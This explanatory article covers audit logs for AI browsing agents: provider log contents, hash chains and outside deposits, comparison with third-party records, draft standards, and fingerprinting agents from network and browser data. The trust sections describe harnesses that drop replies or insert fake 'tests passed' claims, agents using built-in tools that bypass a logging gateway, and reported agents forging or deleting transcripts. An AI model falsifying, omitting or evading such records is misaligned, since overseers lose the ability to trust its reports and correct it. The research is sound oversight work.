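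Consent can be broad, though. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an ordinary approval for a website lasts for the agent's work on one message or the whole conversation. Users may also be able to save an "always allow" setting, and an automatic reviewer can check some browser actions in their place. A log entry marked "approved" could therefore mean that Anna read and agreed to the order, or that she allowed the website three weeks earlier. The log should also store the text of the approval request, because Anna could have approved "train ticket, 75.50 euros" without learning that the price included insurance.

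The arrangement of the fields also affects how easy the records are to search. Elastic at first stored each event largely as Cursor supplied it, and found searching miserable because the same command could be in different places depending on the type of event. The company then copied the important fields to fixed positions and kept the original data for reference. Common formats similarly make it easier to search records from different products. Manus' *Record format*, for example, follows the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs, and includes the user, session, type of event, outcome and time.

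### What OpenAI and Anthropic record

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the withdrawn product gave users a fuller record than their employers received. Chats, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the user's conversation history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. The compliance logs that OpenAI supplied to companies included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

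In ChatGPT Work, users can follow the cloud browser's progress in the conversation and take control of the browser. ChatGPT is meant to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as payments and bookings. It is unclear whether this includes joining a mailing list. OpenAI's help page gives no retention period for screenshots and does not mention an action log.

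The records available to companies differ between OpenAI's products. *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, reports that the compliance logs for ChatGPT Work contain prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls. It therefore describes logs from the services where the agent works, such as Slack and GitHub, as mandatory. For Codex, Elastic lists tool calls among the records that its software can fetch from OpenAI's compliance system. Because Codex can also operate a browser, the same purchase might leave a list of tool calls or only a conversation, depending on which product the employee used.

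Only Enterprise and Edu customers can access these logs, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* gives a retention period of 30 days. A company that notices an unwanted subscription on a later bill may find the relevant entries gone unless it has been downloading them continuously. Atlas, the browser that OpenAI discontinued in August, produced no compliance logs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*.

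Anthropic gives its Enterprise customers more detail. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, administrators can obtain the prompts, responses, tool calls and text results of sessions in the Claude extension for Chrome and several other products. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic assembles the transcript from the requests that reach its servers and keeps it for six years unless the customer sets another period. Sessions of the Cowork agent that run in Anthropic's cloud have no default retention period.

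The transcripts leave out the model's reasoning and all images, which is a serious gap for browsing agents. If Claude used a screenshot to choose where to click, the transcript may contain the click's position but has only a placeholder for the screenshot.

According to the documentation, transcripts of local sessions show what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". A transcript would not include a change to a page unless the extension sent that change to Anthropic. It also omits the response if the user cancels the request before the response is complete. Customers who have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy rules get no Chrome extension transcripts through this service.

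A provider's "audit log" may contain no agent actions. Anthropic's audit logs record what administrators and members do, but not prompts or responses. A sample event in Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the time, the person, an IP address and the fact that the person created a chat. Such an event would help establish who used Claude on a certain afternoon, but not what Claude did on the rail company's website.

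### Storage, secrets and personal data

Storage is usually the smallest cost of recording. The web agents in *HANSEL* took about 12 steps per task. If every step produced a 200-kilobyte screenshot, a company running a thousand tasks a day would collect about 2.4 gigabytes a day, or less than a terabyte a year. Session replays of complicated pages can be larger than screenshots, and text entries are much smaller.

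Shortening a record to save space can remove the important part. By default, Anthropic's service cuts each tool input and each text result to 10,000 bytes when an administrator retrieves a transcript. The text of a long checkout page can exceed that limit, and a line about insurance may come after the cut. Administrators can raise the limit to about one megabyte, and should do so when looking for omitted details.

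Passwords and personal data are a harder problem. Anthropic warns that its transcripts of local sessions do not mask web addresses, credentials or personal data. A password that an employee types into the chat could therefore remain available to compliance reviewers for six years. Further copies may exist on laptops, where Anthropic says the coding agent Claude Code stores its transcripts unencrypted for 30 days by default.

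BrowserOS masks any field that a web page marks as a password field. Card numbers, security codes and home addresses often go into ordinary fields, so this rule alone would not mask them. The recordings also contain other people's data. An agent that searches an inbox for a booking confirmation may record private messages from people who don't know the recipient uses one.

It is safer never to record secrets at all. OpenAI's cloud browser has a separate sign-in form that sends the password to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Anthropic says Claude can work with the password manager 1Password, which fills in the password on the page so that Claude never receives it. A company can likewise store "card ending in 4421" in its own logs instead of the full number.

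Protecting a user's private information can leave gaps in the record. OpenAI took no screenshots while a user had control of ChatGPT agent's browser. This protected passwords, but if the user ticked a box during that time, no screenshot would show it, and a later reader could easily blame the agent. The log should at least record when control passed to the user and back.

### Employees who share a browser with an agent

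A company that logs its agents' actions also logs the work of the people who use them. Elastic found that its logs gave a detailed picture of how individual engineers worked, and it restricted access to the small team that runs the system. It chose not to collect prompts, model responses or the contents of files, but the logs still include full commands, which can contain passwords or reveal what someone is working on. Before the main rollout, Elastic published an internal page explaining what it collected and who could search the logs. It reports that staff asked about unusual cases but did not object to the logging itself.

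Leaving out prompts also makes the log less useful for finding unwanted actions, because a reviewer cannot tell whether the employee asked for travel insurance. Anthropic's transcripts include prompts, but reviewers can then read everything else the employee wrote to Claude. Employees may also misunderstand how private their conversations are. In ChatGPT's business version, a user can lock a chat with a PIN, but authorised reviewers can still read it through the compliance system. OpenAI logs all authenticated requests to that system for security and compliance.

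A recorder at the gateway or in the operating system is even more intrusive when an agent works in an employee's usual browser, because it also captures the employee's own browsing. BrowserOS loads its recorder only into tabs that the agent opened. This leaves the user's other tabs unrecorded, but it would also miss an agent's work in a tab the user already had open. OpenAI's Chrome extension, for instance, is intended for tasks that need the user's existing tabs and logins.

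Giving the agent its own browser avoids much of this conflict. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes one that is separate from the user's Chrome profile, though both the user and ChatGPT can see the page. An employer could record everything in such a browser without recording the employee's Chrome. The employee would have to sign in to websites again, and would need to know that their own actions in the agent's browser are recorded too.

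## Whether the record can be trusted

Comparing an agent's report with its action log only helps if the log is reliable. A log has integrity if its entries haven't changed since the recorder wrote them, and completeness if it has an entry for every action. Cryptography protects integrity well and with little computation, but it does much less to ensure completeness. A principal needs a complete log to find, for example, a subscription missing from the agent's report.

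### A hash chain in four entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Most designs for agent logs use SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a SHA-256 hash. A hash chain uses this property to link each log entry to the one before.

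Kodathala (2026) describes a typical design in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and logs every decision. Each entry *n* stores its sequence number, the hash of the previous entry and its own hash:

*hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n − 1), n, contents of entry n )*

The contents go into the calculation in a standardised form, because two programs that wrote the same fields in a different order would otherwise get different hashes. For the train purchase, with invented hashes cut to four characters, the log might look like this:

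| No. | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:51, click "Accept all" | 0000 | 9c41 |
| 2 | 14:03:10, tick "Travel insurance" | 9c41 | 27be |
| 3 | 14:03:14, tick "Newsletter" | 27be | e05a |
| 4 | 14:03:22, click "Submit" | e05a | 71d3 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Seat reservation" to hide the insurance, a verifier who recomputes the hashes from the start gets 5f08 for entry 2 instead of 27be. If the forger also replaces the stored hash with 5f08, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists 27be as the hash of entry 2.

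Deleting entry 2 doesn't work either. The numbers would jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 would refer to a hash that no remaining entry has. Renumbering entry 3 changes its hash, because the number is part of the calculation. But the forger can cut off the end of the log, because entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. Only someone who knows about entry 4 would notice it was gone.

### Rebuilding the chain

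Someone who controls the whole log can delete entry 2, renumber the others and recompute every later hash. The new log has three entries with the hashes 9c41, b66f and 1d92, and it passes every check. The forger needs no secret because the hash function is public. Signatures on the entries help only if the forger does not have the signing key.

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) proposes a verifiable log for agents on personal computers. Its guarantees explicitly exclude an attack by a user with full administrator rights, who could stop the logger, change the stored data and reconstruct the log. That user is usually the computer's owner, so a shop in a dispute with the owner would have little reason to accept the log as evidence.

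The remedy is for the log's operator to deposit the latest hash with an outside party. If the operator sent 71d3 at 14:04, a rebuilt log that ends in 1d92 will not match it, and neither will a shortened log that ends in e05a. The outside party only has to keep the hash and the time, and learns nothing about the purchase. Kodathala's gateway can output the latest hash, but the operator has to arrange the deposit, for example in locked cloud storage or a public append-only log.

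A deposit protects only earlier entries. If an operator deposits a hash every midnight, an intruder who takes over the machine at 5 p.m. can rewrite every entry made since the last deposit. The intruder can also add false entries with correct hashes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Flight Recorder* that no deposit can guarantee the truth of entries written after such a takeover. More frequent deposits leave fewer earlier entries open to rewriting. Their recorder combines 100 entries into one hash and posts it to a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or about a quarter of a cent per deposit. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting copy of the log, without false alarms.

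They think a blockchain is needed only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party beforehand. Otherwise, a timestamp service or a public log can be simpler and cheaper, and write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits.

Hash chains also have to allow deletion, since people can be entitled to have their personal data erased. Kodathala's gateway stores each entry's contents encrypted and computes the chain from a hash of those contents, so an operator can erase the contents and keep the entry, and the chain still verifies.

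### Two worlds with the same log

None of these safeguards can reveal an action that the recorder never logged. If it had skipped the newsletter tick, the log would contain three entries, numbered 1 to 3, with a valid chain and a properly deposited hash. A gap in the numbers can reveal a deleted entry, but a skipped action leaves no gap because the recorder numbers only the actions it logs.

Zhao (2026) turns this observation into a proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In the proof, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out but never invents any. Other parties, such as the operator of a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through their systems. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the available records to reach one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable.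 Zhao calls a rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

An agent's log can look the same whether or not every email it sent had a valid authorisation. In one case, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both authorised. In another, it sent those two and a third, *c*, which had no authorisation, and left *c* out of the log. The log lists only *a* and *b* in both cases, with identical hashes and signatures.

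Write *R(w)* for the records that the auditor can read in world *w*, and *V* for the verdict that the rule derives from them. Then

*R(world 1) = R(world 2)*, and therefore *V(R(world 1)) = V(R(world 2))*.

The verdict cannot be "supported", because the claim is false in world 2, or "contradicted", because the claim is true in world 1. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both worlds, even though the agent in world 1 did nothing wrong.

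A sound rule can never return "supported" if an unauthorised action could always have taken place without changing any record outside the audited party's control. Signatures, hash chains and outside deposits don't change this, because the audited party computes all of them from the entries it chose to write.

An agent's own log can be evidence against it but can never clear it. A single logged email is enough to refute the claim that the agent acted only with authorisation, provided that someone else holds a complete list of authorisations and none of them covers the email. Such a refutation assumes that the audited party invents nothing, since a fabricated entry could make an innocent agent look guilty.

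A log can be incomplete without any bad intent. Kodathala connected two agent products to a gateway but left their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway, so even an intact gateway log would have missed that action.

Other designers of tamper-evident logs accept the same restriction. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026) assigns responsibility for accidents among groups of agents and robots. They assume that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. An auditor who has only the record cannot see anything outside that channel.

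### Twenty-eight falsified runs

Zhao cites an experiment in which a harness falsified its own log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the coding harness aider, which saves the conversation between user and model in a file. They added a hash chain over that record and then changed the code that writes the record.

In 14 runs, the altered harness left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph at the end that the model hadn't written, saying the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The researchers then recomputed the hash chain entry by entry, and it verified in all 28 runs.

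The researchers kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer, so they recorded at both points. A relay between the harness and the model stored every request and reply, and a separate recorder logged each program that started and each file that changed. The ledger had its own hash chain and an outside timestamp.

A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. It counted anything in the ledger but not in the record as an omission, and anything in the record but not in the ledger as a fabrication or an alteration. It found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs, and it reported no discrepancies in 28 runs of the unaltered harness.

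The chain was bound to fail, because it covered only what the harness wrote. The ledger's perfect score comes from an easy test, since the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they altered 115 records in five formats, and the comparison found 109 of the changes. They had written the rules for splitting each format into comparable pieces without using these records. With the exceptions they had defined beforehand, the program also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. This fell to one only after they added more exceptions.

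They then fixed all rules before running three harnesses with a model from another company. This time the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it reported real omissions in some of them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the record lacked at least one call the model had made. The harness had not carried out the rejected calls, so the record omitted attempts rather than completed actions, but nothing in it showed that calls were missing.

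Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could spot altered records without a second log. One language model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of unaltered ones. A majority of three human readers caught 37% of the altered records. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked two models directly whether a record was faithful, one flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

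The tests used coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to browsing, though the lack of a second log probably does. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen had nothing similar.

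### A recorder the agent cannot reach

An outside log can support a claim of completeness only if the agent can neither change it nor bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced both conditions in the 84 runs with fixed rules. The harness had no permission to write to the part of the ledger that recorded its traffic, and its only network connection went through the relay. No connection by any other route succeeded.

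Records need to be kept out of an agent's reach because the agent might tamper with them. Brömme (2026) reports in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that investigators of an incident at OpenAI this year documented agents trying to forge, edit or delete transcripts.

Kodathala suggests three ways to stop an agent from bypassing a gateway. The weakest is a program that checks the agent's settings for built-in tools that should be off. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all passwords and keys at the gateway, which inserts them only into approved requests. An agent that found another way out could still read public pages, but it couldn't sign in to Anna's account at the rail company.

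A log of the traffic between harness and model can contain false information. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log, so the log contained the false passes too. The other recorder had stored each test program's exit code, which revealed the false passes in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change.

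For a browsing agent, the equivalent would be a harness that passes on a doctored confirmation page. The rail company's server takes the place of the test program, and the principal does not control that server. A network recorder that can decrypt the traffic can store the page that arrived, but only the company knows what its server did with the order.

With a cloud agent, the provider may run the model, the harness, the browser and the network connection. A separate log inside the company can expose a faulty harness, but it does not protect against a provider that wants to hide something. Dai and colleagues faced a similar problem, since whoever ran their test system could have rewritten the ledger. They solved it by retrieving the model company's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. This works only if the model company and the operator are different organisations.

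### Comparing the log with other parties' records

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. To check whether a company's books are complete, they start from sources the company does not control, such as confirmations from its customers, and look for the matching entries. To check whether the recorded events took place, they start from the entries and look for matching evidence in those sources. Zhao recommends doing both with an agent's log.

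The outside record must be one that every action of the relevant kind has to reach. For the train purchase, the candidates cover different actions:

| Outside record | Would expose if missing from the log | Would not expose |
|---|---|---|
| Card statement | Any payment with that card | Free subscriptions, or what a total included |
| Rail company's records | The insurance and the mailing-list sign-up | Anything the agent did on other websites |
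| Anna's inbox | Orders and sign-ups that trigger an email | Sign-ups without an email, or emails that the agent deleted |
| Gateway that can decrypt traffic | Every form sent through it | Clicks that send no request |

A match also requires a shared detail, such as an order number, an amount or a precise time. Zhao gives the invented example of a company whose mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. The comparison proves that something is missing, but not what happened. The agent could have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the log could have lost an entry, or a person could have used the same account. The cause can't be determined until another record identifies the sender. Most websites would have the same difficulty with an agent that uses its principal's login.

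The proof assumes that outside parties keep accurate records, which is a strong assumption about a company that profits from the action. If the rail company had pre-ticked the insurance box, its database might still record that the customer selected insurance. The card issuer has less of a stake, but it only has the total charged.

A principal also has to know who holds the records needed to check an agent's log. Nobody can collect the records of every website the agent might have visited, so a claim that the log contains everything is practically impossible to support. Zhao therefore requires a claim to specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Every payment with this card in November appears in the agent's log" can meet that standard. Meta's promise of an audit trail of everything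 Muse has done would have to be split into claims like this before anyone could check it.

### Article 12 and the draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that can log events automatically for as long as the systems are in use. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. A provider that logs its own agent could therefore comply with a record that no outsider can check for completeness.

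The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, but an amendment passed in July postponed it. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that screens job applicants might qualify, but one that buys train tickets is unlikely to.

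Zhang also notes that Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, so a company with a high-risk use would probably have to store its own copies. Zhang's main objection is that Article 12 assumes a central provider controls the log, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer may be provider, user and overseer at once.

Technical standards could be more specific. Sharif (2026) has submitted *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is one person's draft without formal IETF backing, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. The 19 August version still gives the AI Act's old starting date.

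The format links its records in a hash chain and allows signatures and outside timestamps. The August version added rules on who writes the log. At the two lowest of five trust levels, an agent may record itself, which Sharif acknowledges is weaker evidence because the agent could omit actions. From the third level up, a separate component such as a gateway "SHOULD" write the records, which in IETF documents means this is recommended but not required.

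A stricter rule covers high-risk systems. Before an agent sends a message, moves money or changes anything else outside itself, the recorder must write an entry with the decision to allow the action. If a gateway enforces this rule, it could help make the record more complete, because a purchase couldn't go through without an entry. The rule has no effect on actions that bypass the gateway.

Kodathala's agents suppressed their audit trails by using their built-in tools, even though an independent component wrote the records. Sharif's draft therefore goes too far when it states that this is impossible. The draft forbids gaps in the chain, but its verification procedure checks only the trail itself, including its hashes, order, times and signatures. The procedure never compares the trail with anyone else's records, so a verifier would not notice an action that was never recorded.

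To protect privacy, the format stores the data an agent enters only as hashes. An auditor who opened the entry for "Submit" would find a 64-character string instead of the insurance choice. The operator would have to keep the original form in a separate system, and the auditor could then use the hash to verify that nobody had changed it.

Other drafts cover who writes the log in more detail. One IETF draft on audit architecture has several parties generate records and links them to the user's intent and authorisation. In AGTP-LOG, another draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the platform that operates the log signs each statement, so an agent cannot forge its own records. An IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident records. But Zhao observes that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient, so an entry could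 record a purchase without recording what the agent bought.

Zhao proposes that standards require a named second recorder for every kind of consequential action and routine comparison of the two records. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the comparison, since it creates another copy of personal data. The card issuer is an obvious second recorder for payments, but it is hard to think of one for mailing lists other than the companies that run them.

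## Detecting agents from network and browser data

The rail company can keep a second record of the purchase, but if the agent uses Anna's login, that record does not show whether Anna or her agent ticked the insurance box. To find out, the company must first recognise the agent. This is hardest with a silent agent, which uses an ordinary browser session and does not identify itself. To detect one, the company has to rely on a fingerprint, a set of technical or behavioural traits typical of one kind of visitor.

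### What a browser sends before the first click

The server first receives an internet address. Public databases list the owner of each block of addresses, such as a home internet provider, a university or a data centre. Few people browse from a data centre, so an address there hints at automation, though some company networks and VPN services also use data-centre addresses.

The browser then opens an encrypted connection. Its first message, the ClientHello, is itself readable and lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) that the browser supports. These lists differ between programs. JA4 is a widely used format that condenses them into a short string:

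`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`

Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* describes the three parts of a JA4 fingerprint. If the first part is `t13d1516h2`, `t` stands for the transport protocol TCP, `13` for version 1.3 of the encryption standard TLS, and `d` for a message that names the website's domain. `15` and `16` are the numbers of cipher suites and extensions the browser offered, and `h2` means it prefers HTTP/2. The second part is a shortened hash of the sorted cipher suites. According to Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, the third is a hash of the sorted extensions combined with the supported signature methods. Every copy of a program with the same lists produces the same string, so JA4 can identify a kind of software but not a person.

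The ClientHello also depends on the machine. Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, orders its cipher suites differently depending on whether the processor has built-in support for AES encryption. JA4 sorts the list and loses this detail, but Kang and colleagues recorded the order separately. Their six agents fell into two stable groups by cipher order, probably because they ran on different machines, not because their software differed.

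Each request also carries headers, which are short lines of text. The User-Agent header names the browser and operating system, and Accept-Language lists the user's preferred languages. Chromium-based browsers add "client hints" that repeat some of this information. A program can put any text in its headers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that scrapers copy the names of popular AI assistants because websites are reluctant to block those assistants. The security company Fingerprint therefore checks whether a visitor using ChatGPT's or Claude's name comes from that service's IP address range.

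Finally, the page can run a script that reads the browser's attributes, such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and permission settings. These attributes give the most detail, but the site receives them only after the page has loaded, and never from a visitor that doesn't run scripts.

### Contradictions

Most of these values are ordinary on their own, but some combinations should not occur. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a request from ChatGPT agent in which the User-Agent header gave the operating system as macOS and a client hint gave it as Linux.

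Kang and colleagues found contradictions in the headers of two of their agents. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the User-Agent header did not match the client hints. The header usually named Microsoft's Edge browser, while the hints named headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Browser Use sent impossible combinations in 89% of its requests. For example, it requested an image embedded in a page but sent a header indicating that the request did not come from a page.

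Detection companies have used such checks for years. Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues examined four commercial detection scripts in *FP-CRAWLERS* (2020). One script tested whether the browser could play the sound formats that its stated version supports. Another checked that the usable area of the screen was no larger than the whole screen. Fonts and graphics chips can also contradict the operating system named in the User-Agent header.

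In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much commercial bot detection improves when contradictions in visitors' data are also checked. They bought supposedly realistic traffic from 20 sellers and sent it to a website with secret addresses, so they knew that every visitor was a bot. Two commercial services detected only 55% and 47% of the 507,080 requests. Visitors that claimed to be iPhones had 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones had only 12. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and nearly all its requests came from European IP addresses, but only 56% had a matching browser time zone.

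Rules based on these contradictions caught 48% and 45% of the requests that the two services had missed. The rules also flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests from students at the researchers' university, which is a high rate if bots are rare among a site's visitors. The researchers suspect these students were experimenting with tools that change the User-Agent header.

### How many websites check for automation

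In December 2018, Vastel and colleagues sent an easily recognisable crawler to 10,000 popular websites, and 291 of them (2.9%) blocked it. Of those, 93 used browser fingerprinting.

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser configurations in February and March 2026. On 15.2% of sites, headless Chromium received an error code that usually means refusal, compared with about 7% for Chromium with a visible window and both versions of Firefox. The gap exists mainly because headless Chromium names itself in its headers. In a follow-up experiment on 784 of the sites that had refused only this browser, the headers alone explained 75% of the refusals.

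The increase from 2.9% to 15.2% is only a rough measure of growth because the two studies used different methods. Vastel and colleagues compared screenshots and excluded sites that also refused ordinary visitors. Gundelach and colleagues counted error codes and connected from a German data centre, which may have provoked some refusals. They attributed 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection. The other 18% refused every configuration and may have been blocking the region or the data centre.

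Many more sites look for automation than block it. Of the 7,944 sites that Gundelach and colleagues could analyse, 46% checked for at least one browser property that has no use except detecting automation. The most common was `navigator.webdriver`, which a browser sets to "true" when certain automation software controls it. A site may record the result without acting on it, so an agent that isn't blocked may still have been detected.

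Blocking depended much more on a site's infrastructure provider than on its popularity. At least one browser configuration was unwelcome on 37% of sites served by Cloudflare, 26% of those served by Akamai and 5% of those served by Google. The study covered only home pages, so it provides little evidence about sign-in and checkout pages, where a site has more reason to be strict.

These defences also obstruct auditors. An auditor who sends an automated browser to see what an agent encountered may receive an error page instead. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that had crawled websites with automated browsers, and 83% of them did not discuss blocking.

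### Twelve tools on ten honeysites

A honeysite is a website that researchers build to record how visitors behave. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built ten, one unprotected and nine with different defences. Each showed a clock, a form and an identifier that changed whenever the page loaded. To succeed, an agent had to submit the form with the current identifier, which proved that it was using the live page.

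The researchers tested twelve tools. Three were simple scrapers that download pages without a browser, three were conventional browser automation frameworks, and six were AI tools: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Crawl4AI mainly extracts page content and had a simpler task than the others. For comparison, the researchers also made 40 visits by hand. They started 1,449 visits in January and February 2026, and 1,383 produced usable data.

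They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the tool behind each visit. They excluded the scrapers, which left 1,370 visits. They trained on 80% of these and tested on the other 20%, repeating this ten times with different splits. The "browser" row includes the headers.

| Data available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address and its owner | 59.6% |
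| JA4 | 45.4% |
| Address and JA4 | 80.6% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

IP addresses could not tell the local agents apart, because they all used the researchers' own network. They were also an unreliable sign of cloud agents. An address database classified 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to hosting companies or data centres, but only 2% of Browser Use's and 1% of Skyvern's. Browser Use and Skyvern route visits through home internet connections, and their agents' visits came from 35 and 34 different networks, respectively.

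JA4 identified some cloud agents well but local ones poorly. ChatGPT Agent had the same JA4 in all 65 of its connections, and no other tool shared it. Claude for Chrome runs in the user's own Chrome, and its connections had the same JA4 values as those of people using that browser.

Browser attributes were more distinctive because some cloud agents run on identical virtual machines. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, a combination that hardly any real laptop has. Skyvern reported 32 cores, while Browser Use's cloud machines reported 2 to 64. With browser data alone, the classifier confused only Browser Use's normal cloud version with its stealth mode.

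### The V-score of one fingerprint

Fayolle and colleagues wanted to know which values characterise a tool, so they gave every value a V-score. For attribute *A*, value *v* and tool *t*, it is

*V(A, v, t) = P(A = v | t) · [1 − P(A = v | other tools)]*.

The first factor is the probability of the value in the tool's own visits, and the second is how rare the value is in all other visits. A score of 1 means the value appears in every visit by the tool and in no others.

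The JA4 string shown earlier was the most common one for Browser Use's cloud version. It occurred in 126 of that version's 128 connections, and in 116 of the 1,230 connections from all other visitors. The score is therefore

*V = 126/128 · (1 − 116/1,230) = 0.984 · 0.906 ≈ 0.89*.

The other 116 connections all came from Browser Use's stealth mode, which runs on the same cloud infrastructure. If we count both versions as one tool, the value occurs in 242 of its 247 connections and nowhere else, and the score rises to 0.98.

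Even that score would be a poor reason to block visitors. The value was rare among the visits in this experiment, but it may be common elsewhere. Cloudflare explains the JA4 format using a string with the same two hashes, and illustrates it with a connection from Chrome on Linux. A rail company that treated the value as proof of Browser Use could turn away people with an ordinary browser.

A tool's A-score for an attribute is the sum of the V-scores of all the tool's values, and is meant to show how well the attribute identifies the tool. For JA4, Claude for Chrome has an A-score of 0.86, although people using Chrome had all the same values. The score is high because the second factor pools all other visits, so a value shared with people still looks rare if most of the other tools don't have it. The classifier's low accuracy with JA4 alone is a better guide to what a website could do with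 JA4.

### Six agents and five page scenarios

Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent went through seven pages 30 times. The pages contained five scenarios:

- a form with a submit button, in three versions, one of which had a button that did not work
- a long text with a button at the end that revealed a counterargument
- a button that appeared only when the mouse pointer was over a panel
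- a quiz in which the labels in the page's code did not match the visible answers
- a button whose confirmation appeared after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds

The researchers also recorded 30 people and 90 visits by three conventional crawlers. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on all but one of each visitor type's runs and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until they had tested every run. With all the data, it identified the six agents and the people with 100% accuracy. It did just as well with only their behaviour on the page, such as typing and mouse movements, so the perfect score doesn't show how much the network data contributed.

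The classifier did much worse without behavioural data. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that were correct with the share of cases it found, was 0.74 for data from the encrypted connection and 0.79 for headers. It recognised the crawlers perfectly, which raised both averages. For the six agents and the people alone, the average was 0.64 for connection data and 0.70 for headers.

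The classifier scored zero on Google's agent with both kinds of data, never identifying it correctly. The agent's connections and headers were almost identical to those of the Anthropic and OpenAI agents. All three named headless Chrome in their headers, so a website could easily have recognised them as automated but not told them apart. The low scores therefore matter less to a platform that only wants to separate software from people.

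The researchers also found that almost every page request from an agent had its headers in a different order. They attribute this to the agents' reasoning, but this explanation is doubtful because the browser, not the model, normally assembles the headers. The logging software may have caused the variation, because it was written in Go, whose standard web library does not preserve header order. The finding matters little for the classification, since the average F1 score for headers fell only from 0.79 to 0.74 when the researchers removed header order and other features that might identify the source.

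Kang and colleagues also tested how soon a website could identify a visitor. After three requests, the combined data gave an average F1 score of just over 0.60 across agents, people and crawlers. A browser can send three requests while loading a single page, so the website could classify a visitor early enough to decide what to show next, but the classification is too inaccurate to justify refusing a customer. The researchers suggest showing an introductory page without sensitive content while the website collects more data.

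### Two laptops and a borrowed one

Neither experiment had a realistic sample of people. In the honeysite study, the researchers made the 40 human visits themselves, on two Linux laptops. All 30 participants in the study by Kang and colleagues used a laptop belonging to the research team, which protected their privacy but gave them all the same technical fingerprint. Real customers have old phones, office computers, unusual browsers and privacy extensions, any of which could make them look like an agent.

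The classifier may also have learned differences between the laboratory set-ups. In the honeysite study, about half the human visits used Firefox, while Claude's extension ran only in Chrome. The screen size most characteristic of people was 2560 × 1440, compared with 1920 × 1080 for Claude. These differences disappear when someone sometimes buys tickets herself and sometimes lets Claude's extension do it, because the screen and browser stay the same.

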